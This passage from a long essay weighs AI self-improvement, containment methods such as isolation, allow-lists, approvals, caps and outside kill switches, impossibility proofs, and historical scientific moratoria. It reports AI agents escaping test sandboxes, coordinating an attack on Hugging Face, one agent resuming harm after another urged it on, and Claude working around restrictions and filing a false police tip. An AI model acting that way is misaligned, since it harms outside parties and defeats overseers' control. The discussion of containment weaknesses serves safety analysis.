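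None of them shows whether doubling research effort yields more or less than one doubling of capability, either. To find out, a company would have to compare the research behind successive improvements with the resulting gains, while accounting for growth in its computing power. OpenAI found, for example, that its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but its computing power had also grown significantly.

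### What this means for a frontier company

A frontier company has the models, researchers and computers to run the whole self-improvement loop. For now, the loop requires people, so a company that discovers a mistake can usually stop. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its September report.

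The same report shows how pausing work on one model can do little to slow research overall. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. A company that wants to slow the whole self-improvement loop has to limit its total research computing, or it may just move the research to another model.

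A company also has to decide on limits beforehand. If a short record of growth cannot confirm an explosion, it could wait too long for proof. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long each round of improvement takes, especially for the main stages of training. A fall from six months to one would show outsiders that they had much less time to examine each model before it helped build the next.

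Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model for capability research would directly limit the number of rounds per year. If every round doubled capability, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four doublings a year, a 16-fold gain instead of the 4,096-fold gain from monthly rounds. The rule would also have to cover small improvements between major models, because otherwise a company could keep the loop running while it waited.

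### What this means for a lone developer

A lone developer who rents models, as Wen did, can run only the loop in which an agent rewrites its own scaffold. Ord thinks this loop is very unlikely to take off. A developer could also download an open model and retrain it, but each round would take longer and need more computing power than rewriting a scaffold.

Cost is another limit. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November some were spending up to $23,000 a day. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would cost $1.75 million, not counting any large training runs. The user who ran the money-earning agent for 14 days spent less than $3 a day. But Anthropic's supervision experiment cost $18,000, which many individuals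 could afford, so a lone developer could pay for some real research on small models.

An explosion is therefore much more likely to begin inside a frontier company than on a lone developer's server, which is a good answer to the fear that a lone developer will start one. But lone developers have other reasons to hold back. An agent that can move between servers may be impossible to recall even if it never improves itself, and it could become more capable without doing any research by renting each better model that the frontier companies release.

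## Whether such a system can be contained

The fifth developer may agree that the system could be dangerous and promise to contain it. Containment means limiting what a system can reach and do, for example by isolating it from the internet or capping its computing power. If the promise were reliable enough, much of the case for restraint would no longer apply. Trust in such a promise should depend partly on experience, and the frontier companies gained a good deal of it in 2026.

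### What happened in July and October

In July, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they left their isolated environments and began to cooperate, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that outside investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, but did not affect OpenAI's own customer data or products.

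OpenAI learned about the break-in roughly a week after it happened. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much it mattered. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the model mainly responsible and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which had not covered these tests. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

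The tests had left out many of the safeguards in the versions customers use. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such tests could fall by more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about released products but less so about large groups of agents, because a hundredfold cut could still leave seven attackers out of 700.

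Anthropic's models had fewer barriers to get past, because their tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. The company that built the tests had connected them to the internet by mistake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in a test. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

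On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them nearly 12 weeks later.

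Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal and attributed most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and began changing its training. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that it also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The harm in all these incidents was small, but the organisations involved had professional security staff, and some still took weeks to notice what their models had done.

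### What the proof of impossibility rules out

Some computer scientists have argued that perfect containment is impossible even in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) bases its proof on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program and every input.

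Suppose somebody had a checker, Harm(R, D), that always answered correctly whether program R would harm people if it ran on data D. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, in isolation, so that this step harms nobody.
2. It then does something that harms people.

The new program reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can determine this for every T, the checker cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no control could stop it in all the cases where it would do harm and only in those cases.

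The proof defines containment exactly: the control must block harmful actions and allow all others. It therefore rules out a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. Engineers can still build one that never passes a harmful program, as long as they accept that it will also reject some harmless ones. In the extreme case, a computer in a locked room with the power off is safe, but its harmless actions are blocked too.

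Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a related reply in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They accept that nobody can judge every possible program, but argue that engineers have to judge only the system they build, and can choose a design that makes judging easier. For example, an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always stops. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, and in principle engineers could check them all. In practice they couldn't, because a 300-bit input already has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

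Melo and colleagues suggest a second program that checks each output and substitutes a harmless one if it finds a problem. But it is difficult to write a program that detects harm. The safety guarantee can also be lost when a developer runs the model in a loop as an agent, because the second program checks single outputs and the agent may never stop producing them. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee by limiting the number of steps, so that the agent always halts.

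Alfonseca and colleagues expected this kind of answer. They point out that proofs of correctness exist for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a system meant to deal with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted, because it would have to take in the state of the world. They also concede that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war, and that no app has, but they doubt this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence.

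So the proof gives the other four no reason to think the fifth developer's system will escape, but it does give them reason to distrust a developer who promises a system that can solve any problem and is also restricted enough to be certainly safe. To be credible, the developer has to say what the system will be unable to do.

### From no network to a list of permitted sites

The strictest limit is to give the system no network connection. It then cannot defraud anyone, hack other computers or copy itself to them, although people can still use its output elsewhere. It also cannot look anything up or sell anything. A system for designing drugs could still do much of its work if its developer loaded the scientific literature beforehand. A money-earning agent such as Automaton would be pointless without a connection.

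Isolation depends on the connection really being off and on the people who read the output being careful with it. A superintelligence might persuade one of them to let it out, and Bostrom has argued that even minimal communication leaves some danger. The first condition failed in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside partners to run cybersecurity tests in an environment whose only connection is to the model itself, and to verify this before every test. A lone developer who rents a model cannot remove that last connection, because the model runs on another company's computers.

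With read-only access, the system can load web pages but cannot fill in forms, post messages or pay for anything. This restriction would have prevented the false tip to the police. It hardly reduces the value of a system that summarises research, but it rules out trade, email and most work for customers. On the internet, the developer can only roughly separate reading from acting, because every request for a page sends some information out, so somebody also has to watch the outgoing traffic. Read-only access also does not limit what the system learns, which matters if the developer plans to relax the restriction later.

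A developer could instead let the system act only on a short list of sites whose owners have agreed to it. Most of the risk then falls on people who accepted it, which partly answers the objection from consent. But the system loses access to most of the world's customers and services, and each new kind of work may need another agreement. Containment also depends on every listed site being secure and providing no route to other sites. Since July, OpenAI has been building its networks so that a breach of one service does not by itself give access to the internet.

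### Approvals, caps and trial releases

If the system has wider access, a person can approve each action that affects outsiders. This could stop nearly any harmful action that the person understands, but it is slow. Someone who spent 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages in the July incident would need 583 hours, or about 15 working weeks. In practice the developer would have to require approval for only a few kinds of action, such as payments and messages to strangers, and trust the software to identify them correctly.

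Approval also works only if the person is willing to say no. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. And the system must be unable to get permission elsewhere. During the July attack, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

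Caps on money, computing power and copies limit the scale of damage. Suppose an agent costs $10 a day to run and doubles its number of copies daily. Without a cap, it would have 1,024 copies after ten days, but a budget of $500 a day would limit it to 50. A cap on computing power also slows self-improvement. Caps also limit how much useful work the system can do. They do little to prevent harms that cost almost nothing, such as a false accusation, and they work only if the developer controls all the system's money and machines. An agent with its own income can pay for more, so a bank or a hosting company should enforce the cap, rather than code that the agent can edit.

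Staged release means giving the system to a few users before everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A common fault then harms fewer people, though others must wait for the benefits. But staged release relies on the fault showing up during the trial. If the fault occurs independently in each run with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

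| How often the fault occurs | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 run in 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 run in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in about 21 per cent of the British runs, so ten runs would have had about a 90 per cent chance of exposing the problem. A trial of that size would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 runs, and a system with millions of users would then produce it many times. If the fault is an irreversible loss of control, detecting it in a trial would be too late to prevent the harm. Trials on the live internet can also affect people who did not volunteer, as the British test did.

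### A switch that somebody else can use

A shutdown plan limits how long harm lasts. It has few drawbacks until someone uses it, apart from interruptions caused by false alarms. For it to work, someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to act, and be able to reach every running copy. OpenAI's main difficulty in July was noticing the problem.

OpenAI has since been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sensible because staff must justify continuing rather than stopping.

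OpenAI's staff still control whether the system is turned off, however. A developer who has spent years on a system and believes it will save lives is badly placed to be the only person who can turn it off. The fifth developer could give one of the other four control of the account that pays for the servers, so that either of them could stop the system but both would have to agree to restart it. The other developer might sometimes stop it for a poor reason, which would delay the work by a few days.

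An open internet connection removes most of these protections at once. There is no longer a list of permitted sites, and an approval procedure covers only the actions the system submits. The system may find money or computers that the caps do not cover. If it reaches level 3, where it can move itself to new servers, the outsider's switch may stop only the copies somebody knows about.

The developer then has to rely largely on instructions and monitoring. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. In the July cases, Claude had been told that it had no access, and it may have doubted that the systems it found were real. Better wording helps only if the model obeys, so a developer who connects a system to the open internet and calls it contained is mostly predicting that it will behave well.

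### When the system outgrows its tests

Developers of dangerous technology sometimes write a safety case, which is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If the system later rewrites itself, the evidence is about an earlier program. Suppose each round of self-improvement has a 99 per cent chance of preserving whatever made the first version safe, and nobody checks again. The chance that the system is still safe is about 61 per cent after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰) and about 37 per cent after 100.

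In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) treats self-modification as a function that turns one program into the next, and proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Gumbau Mezquita replies directly to Melo and colleagues that checking one finite system establishes nothing about what that system becomes. A system's safety certificate can remain valid only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

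Like the older proof, this one concerns all possible systems, so a developer could still verify a narrow kind of change, such as one that makes the code run faster without changing its outputs. Changes that make the system better at research are much harder to verify, and they are the purpose of self-improvement. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would be just as hard to verify. That is a good objection to relying on a clever supervisor for a complete guarantee, but a device that only cuts the connection when data leaves the building does not need to be clever.

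Self-improvement also makes a system harder to contain. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, who helped investigate the July incident, calls concentrating on secure test environments alone a "losing battle". Cotra's reason is that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motives, will search just as hard for gaps. A system that improves itself could make that gain sooner, while its container stayed the same.

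One response is to let the system improve itself only while offline. The developer would then freeze a version, test it, and connect it to the internet without the ability to change itself. If testing took a month, the connected version would always be at least a month behind the newest one. That is a real drawback, and an agent like Automaton would also lose a main feature. But at least the tests would have been run on the same version that strangers deal with.

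### Promises an objector could accept

How reliable a promise of containment has to be depends on what the objector fears. In the earlier example, the fifth developer's system has a 1 in 100 chance of killing everyone. Containment that worked nine times out of ten would reduce the risk to 1 in 1,000, which is still an expected eight million deaths. A second, equally good layer would reduce it to 1 in 10,000, but only if the two layers failed independently. Anthropic admitted that before its incidents it had largely relied on one layer, the way the test environment was set up.

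Someone worried mainly about spam and fraud could reasonably accept much less. A list of permitted sites, a spending cap enforced by a bank and a switch that an outsider controls would make such harms small and mostly repairable. Someone who fears loss of control should ask for offline operation, a cap on computing power that keeps each new version close to the last one tested, and a new test after every round. Anthropic asks its partners to let the model try to escape before a test begins, under close supervision and without internet access, and to instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. A developer who showed the other four the results of several such trials would give them new evidence.

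Outsiders would need to see more than the developer's summary. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 records and missed one of the four cases, which staff found while assembling material for METR. Its second search covered 481 million records and passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. A person spending one minute on each of those would need about 77 working years to read them.

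Outsiders have the same difficulty. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the evidence. Cotra said they did not think it had deceived them, but Axios reports that they had no way to confirm this. Forlini adds that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, although the trouble began in May. Embedded outside evaluators could start earlier and investigate a problem without such limits.

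Promises about equipment and accounts are easier to check than promises about behaviour. An engineer can inspect a machine's connections in an afternoon, and a hosting company can confirm who can close an account. The other four developers have the skill to do the technical checks, but if they are also competitors, somebody with no stake in the result should join them. For a lone developer, the obvious candidate is the company that rents out the servers or the model, because it can enforce a cap and cut off access without the developer's cooperation.

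## What happened when scientists were asked to hold back

The fifth developer may admit that containment can't be guaranteed but still doubt that waiting would achieve anything, because someone else might soon switch on a similar system. Scientists working on uranium, viruses and human embryos have faced the same doubt. In some cases a whole field held back after a few members asked it to, and in others one person or group refused.

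### The physicists and the chain reaction

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear energy for years, saw the danger at once: if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to share their results privately and publish nothing. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs from letters and interviews how close the plan came to working.

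Only a few laboratories had the equipment and the interest to count the neutrons, and in practice two were doing it, one at Columbia University, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Either could publish alone. Szilard wrote to Paris on 2 February. Much later, in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalled telling Joliot-Curie that nothing should be published if neutrons appeared. According to Weart, the letter only suggested that physicists should perhaps take steps, and promised a cable if they agreed on any. Fermi also wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

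Fermi's first answer to Szilard had been "Nuts!", but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. Above all, the plan still needed the consent of the French.

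Joliot-Curie's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable" but too late, because the American press had already reported a result from Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington result was harmless, but Joliot-Curie cabled back that he would publish. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If somebody else published first, they might lose the money they needed for nuclear power research. They also doubted that anyone could keep the results from Germany.

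On 22 April, Joliot-Curie's group published its estimate of three to four neutrons per fission in *Nature* (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group gave up and released its own papers. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, also reports that the self-censorship "largely collapsed" when Joliot-Curie refused. The French figures convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support the research.

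In 1940 the physicists tried again. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design and persuaded others to do the same. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that reactors could use it. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb.

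Then two physicists at Berkeley, who had missed the connection, published the first step of that route. Protests over the publication helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. The committee withheld the sensitive ones, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks the censorship of American fission research was complete, without any government involvement.

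One refusal wrecked the first attempt, and a later leak helped the second succeed. By the summer of 1940 Germany was defeating France, which made the danger much easier to believe. Breit's plan was also better than Szilard's first one, because nearly every important American paper passed through a few editors, and authors could expect to keep the credit for their discoveries. But the scientists held back only publication, and their research continued until the United States had a bomb. An AI company could keep its work just as secret while still developing AI as fast as it could.

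### Two refusals that few people copied

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They could not enforce this. Gene-editing tools were cheap, and many laboratories could have started such a pregnancy with the help of a fertility clinic.

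In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists who had known about his plans later said they had advised against them. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which allowed that such trials might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. Similarly, if an AI company lists the conditions under which it would stop or build, a determined developer may treat the list as encouragement.

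Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, but it could punish him only after the twins were born, and nobody could undo the edits. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but the health ministry called this premature. No wave of edited births followed. Other scientists had little reason to copy He Jiankui, since they lost nothing by waiting. In 1939, by contrast, the Columbia physicists' silence served no purpose once the French published.

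The third refusal involved a company. Sulphur particles high in the atmosphere reflect sunlight, so releasing enough of them could cool the planet, with uncertain effects on rainfall and weather. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide from Baja California in Mexico. Carabajal reports in *No governance is governance* that it did so without permission and without consulting local people. Nobody seems to have asked the company to wait, but *Experimentation with solar geoengineering will not be allowed in Mexico* (2023), by Mexico's environment ministry, Semarnat, cites an international moratorium on using such technology. The moratorium is a legally non-binding 2010 decision under the UN's biodiversity convention, which the United States never joined.

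On 13 January 2023 Mexico announced that it would prohibit such experiments and stop them if necessary. Semarnat (2023) added that Make Sunsets did not know what its balloons had done, because it had neither monitored nor recovered them. *Why a Startup's Controversial Experiments to Cool the Earth Are on Pause* (de la Garza, 2023) reports that the company halted its Mexican launches until it could work with officials. Within weeks it was launching balloons from Nevada.

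Mexico's response therefore protected Mexico but moved the launches elsewhere. Carabajal worries that irresponsible projects like this one could also discredit legitimate research, so researchers who had waited for permission may suffer because one company didn't. A lone developer who releases an agent could cause a similar reaction. The balloons were too small to affect the climate, so governments had time to respond, but they might have no time to respond to an agent that can copy itself to new servers.

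### Three requests that scientists accepted

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes or drug resistance might escape from the laboratory. In April 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford, one of the inventors of the technique, met at MIT with several colleagues, including James Watson. That July they published an open letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments until an international conference could assess them. Dozens of laboratories could have ignored the letter, and many scientists protested. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and was "universally observed".

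About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most recombinant DNA research resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the researchers it funded. It relaxed the rules over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

The scientists at Asilomar were eager to do the research. The lawyer Alexander Capron, who was there, remembers them as "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be", according to WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*. They could accept a pause because they expected it to end soon, and agreeing on rules was the quickest way to end it. In a 1977 interview that Distillations recounts, Berg said the moratorium had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would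 do if he had to decide again.

Flu researchers paused some of their experiments in 2012 in response to public alarm. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Few other laboratories could do such work safely. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop these experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted about a year, while governments reviewed their safety rules. Journals published both teams' results during that year, and the experiments then resumed in countries that had settled their rules. The argument continued, and from 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld new funding for similar research on flu and two other viruses.

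The most recent call for restraint concerns something nobody can yet build. Living things use left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made from the mirror images of these molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not harm it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria could kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They said nobody should create them unless compelling new evidence showed them to be safe. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell and had stopped.

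The warning led to international meetings in 2025 on where to draw the line, since some research on mirror molecules could produce useful drugs. It is too early to call this a success. Those who issued the warning thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to give up a nearly finished project. Still, the warning came unusually early. In 1935, Szilard had complained of the opposite tendency, that many people think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

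### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the announcement. Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

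The delay came with other voluntary limits. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), more than 100 technical staff moved from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Anthropic also adopted its 14-day wait and paused some model launches. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei was willing to extend the delay if necessary. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

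Unlike Joliot-Curie, Anthropic held back without knowing that its rivals would. But outsiders cannot easily tell how much it gave up. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. That answer is reasonable, but the outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could give a better one by reporting what the company's computers did in December.

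Some evidence suggests that restraint has spread between AI companies. After OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. But both companies were also responding to their own agents' break-ins, which is a simpler explanation. The November delay is better evidence of voluntary restraint, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

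OpenAI soon echoed the call for guardrails, according to the headline of an updated report (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think limiting perplexity would help but that other limits would be better, partly because companies could game the measure. Proposing a common limit is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

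In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race. If so, a six-week delay has to offset the pressure that Anthropic's earlier progress put on everyone else.

### Why six weeks became 2 to 3 days

The AI Futures Project estimates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from the group's computer model of how AI progress could speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

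A six-week delay sets the company back by much less than six weeks because the rest of its research continues. Staff lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 6 per cent faster than the best model they already have, getting it 42 days late would set them back 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of progress. The 6 per cent is invented to show the reasoning, and the real calculation is much more complicated.

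A rule that applies to every new AI model has a larger effect, because each model helps build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much superintelligence would be delayed if a company had to wait before using each new AI model for research. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain by pacing.

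The estimate of 2 to 3 days covers only the postponed training run, not the effect of moving more than 100 people to other work. It also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, a rival loses a possible shortcut. Improving the next model's alignment during that time may also make the same capabilities less dangerous when they arrive. But the company might give the idle computers to other capability research, as happened when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August.

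The figure also leaves out how the example might influence others. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, explains that the AI Futures model assumes a fixed growth in computing power, whatever happens to AI progress. It is therefore poorly suited to showing what would happen if Anthropic's announcement persuaded rivals, investors or governments to change their plans. That influence could easily matter more than the direct effect. If the announcement raised the chance of a six-month slowdown across the industry by 1.4 percentage points, it would add another 2.5 days on average (0.014 × 182). A rise of 10 points would add 18 days. But the example could also do harm if rivals treated the six weeks as a chance to catch up and trained faster.

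Others also need time to follow an example. Biologists took seven months to get from the 1974 letter to Asilomar, and another 16 to reach official rules. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If they are right, AI companies may have less time to agree on rules than the biologists did.

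### What AI has in common with the successes

The table compares the cases on features that could explain why some requests worked.

| Request | Who could act alone | How others could find out | When to review it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain reactions, 1939 | A few laboratories | Published papers | No date | One refusal ended it |
| Chain reactions, 1940 | A few laboratories | Papers sent to journals | No date | Held in the US |
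| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Dozens of laboratories | Papers and grants | At a conference | Held, then became rules |
| H5N1 flu, 2012 | Very few laboratories | Papers and grants | After 60 days | Held for a year |
| Edited embryos, 2015 | Many laboratories and clinics | Often only after a birth | No date | One refusal, few imitators |
| Sulphur releases, 2010 | Anyone with a balloon | Often only if announced | No date | One company refused, then moved |
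| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Nobody yet | Papers and grants | If new evidence appears | Untested |

Seven requests are too few to show which features matter, and they are not a random sample. People are more likely to hear about moratoriums and scandals than about an experiment that a scientist quietly abandoned at a friend's request, or an appeal that everybody ignored. The requests that succeeded also asked for fairly little. The biologists of 1974 paused some experiments for a matter of months, and many may already have shared Berg's worries. The cases are therefore better evidence that voluntary restraint is possible than of how often it works.

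With that caution, having few capable parties probably does help, because it makes agreement easier and leaves fewer chances for one optimist to act alone (the unilateralist's curse). Few parties can build frontier AI for now, but many more can assemble agents like Automaton, so asking all of them to hold back is closer to asking everyone with a balloon.

People find it easier to keep an agreement when they can see others keeping it. University biologists' work is visible because they have to apply for grants and publish papers. A frontier company can train a model without doing either, and even OpenAI took about a week to discover what its own agents had done in July. Embedded evaluators could do for AI some of what journal editors did for Breit, but only at companies that admit them.

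The biggest difference between AI and the successful cases is money. Recombinant DNA attracted commercial interest too, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how a single early experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. But Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, was founded only in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. AI companies already have investors to satisfy. In July 2026 Axios estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI. The moratorium delayed biologists' research by a few months, but an AI company that paused could lose many of its customers.

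Szilard and Breit both saw that people hold back more willingly if doing so does not ruin them. Szilard suggested paying young physicists extra while they could not publish, and Breit's plan protected authors' claims to have made their discoveries first. A common limit like Pachocki's could similarly protect AI companies, because rivals would not overtake a company that stopped at the limit. A company that stops alone has no such protection, which is why race models usually predict that it will start again.

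A date for review is the easiest of these conditions to copy. Berg's colleagues could accept a moratorium that would last until a conference, and the flu researchers initially promised only 60 days, then extended the pause when the rules were not ready. Anthropic's delay also has a rough date, but the company alone will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Nolan, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions. Anthropic could move towards that by publishing, before training starts, the standard its next model has to meet, and by letting its embedded evaluators report whether the model meets it.

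## Who has the authority to say no

Anthropic alone will decide in January whether to start training its next model, because no law requires an official to approve it first. The fifth developer is in a similar position, since the other four can ask for a delay but can't order one. Whether it is wrong to ignore a refusal depends partly on who refused and what gave them the right to.

### Requests, norms, promises and laws

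A request gives a developer a reason to stop, which the developer may weigh against the reasons to continue. The developer owes the people who made the request at least an answer. If the request included a specific written warning, the developer will also find it hard to claim later in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

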